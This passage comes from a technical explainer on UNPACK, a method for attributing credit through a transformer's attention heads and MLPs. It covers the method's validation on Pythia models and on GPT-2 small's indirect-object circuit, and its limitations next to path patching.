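UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the output and passes this credit backward. If a head receives credit $I$, key position $s$ gets

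$$I_s = I\, \frac{\alpha_{qs}\, \langle U_s, d \rangle}{\sum_j \alpha_{qj}\, \langle U_j, d \rangle}$$

where $U_s$ is what the head would copy from $s$ with full attention and $d$ is the direction that matters for the next step. The method divides $I_s$ equally among three branches, for the query, the key and the copied value, and then shares out each branch among the components that contributed to it. Suppose a position has 3 units of credit and two components supplied 6 and 2 of its score through the key. The key branch has 1 unit, so they get 0.75 and 0.25. At an MLP, credit goes to neurons and then to the components that supplied their inputs. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

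This fills the gap at MLPs in ACC++ traces, but with a different kind of result. ACC++ finds signals whose removal would lower an attention weight, while UNPACK divides up credit with the weights and activations held at their recorded values. UNPACK splits credit equally among branches by convention. Its lower limit on the denominators is also a convention, and it keeps credit from growing without bound when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In a check on 15 prompts, the token rankings were no better than chance without this limit, but they worked for every tested limit from 0.2 upwards.

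In one of several tests of the connections, Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each component in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, influences later attention scores and MLP inputs. They then subtracted each component's output from what the later layers read and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the estimated influence and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLPs. These correlations concern a component's total influence over many texts, so they do not validate individual edges on a prompt. A component might also score high on both measures because its output is large, and a comparison with output size alone would show how much the estimate adds.

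To test individual connections, they used the known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. On 100 prompts, the inhibition heads, including 8.6, always appeared among the name-copying heads' query inputs, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the key inputs only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This matches earlier evidence from patching that these heads act through the query. Two other known connections also ranked in the top three on the expected side.

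The method's success was less clear on a number-comparison task. For each of four known connections, at least one of the expected components ranked in the top four, but others ranked much lower. In one connection, six heads are expected to feed an MLP. The best of them ranked second out of 60 and the worst 31st. In a random order, the best of six would rank about ninth.

### Contribution and causal effect

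These rankings leave out the components in layer 0, which receive a lot of credit on almost every prompt. To investigate, Chen and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a third name, so the prompt no longer had a name to identify. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, supplied 4.4% of the credit entering the inhibition heads before the change and 0.2% after it, while head 0.1's share rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. The researchers suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing in much the same way whether or not the task is present.

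Some of this credit may be an artefact of how UNPACK divides a score. Its query and key branches split the raw score for one position, so they also credit amounts that are equal at every key, even though the softmax cancels them. This can't be the whole explanation, because layer-0 heads also rank high on the value branch, where this cancellation doesn't apply.

The comparison with patching also has a limitation. Path patching replaces what one component sends to another with what it would have sent on a control prompt, so a component that writes the same thing on both prompts has no effect. A low effect therefore means that a component doesn't distinguish the task from the control, but the model might still fail without it. In the Pythia experiments, for example, hiding the token embeddings from later MLPs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 1,000 in every model.

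A component can also contribute a lot without being necessary, if another component would take over its role. This appeared to happen when Kamath and colleagues steered heads in Haiku. UNPACK cannot detect this from a single run. Comparing credit on matched prompts can at least separate task-specific contributions from constant ones, but it requires a control prompt that removes the task and changes little else. Chen and colleagues had no such control for number comparison, so they could not tell which of the high-ranking layer-0 components mattered for that task.
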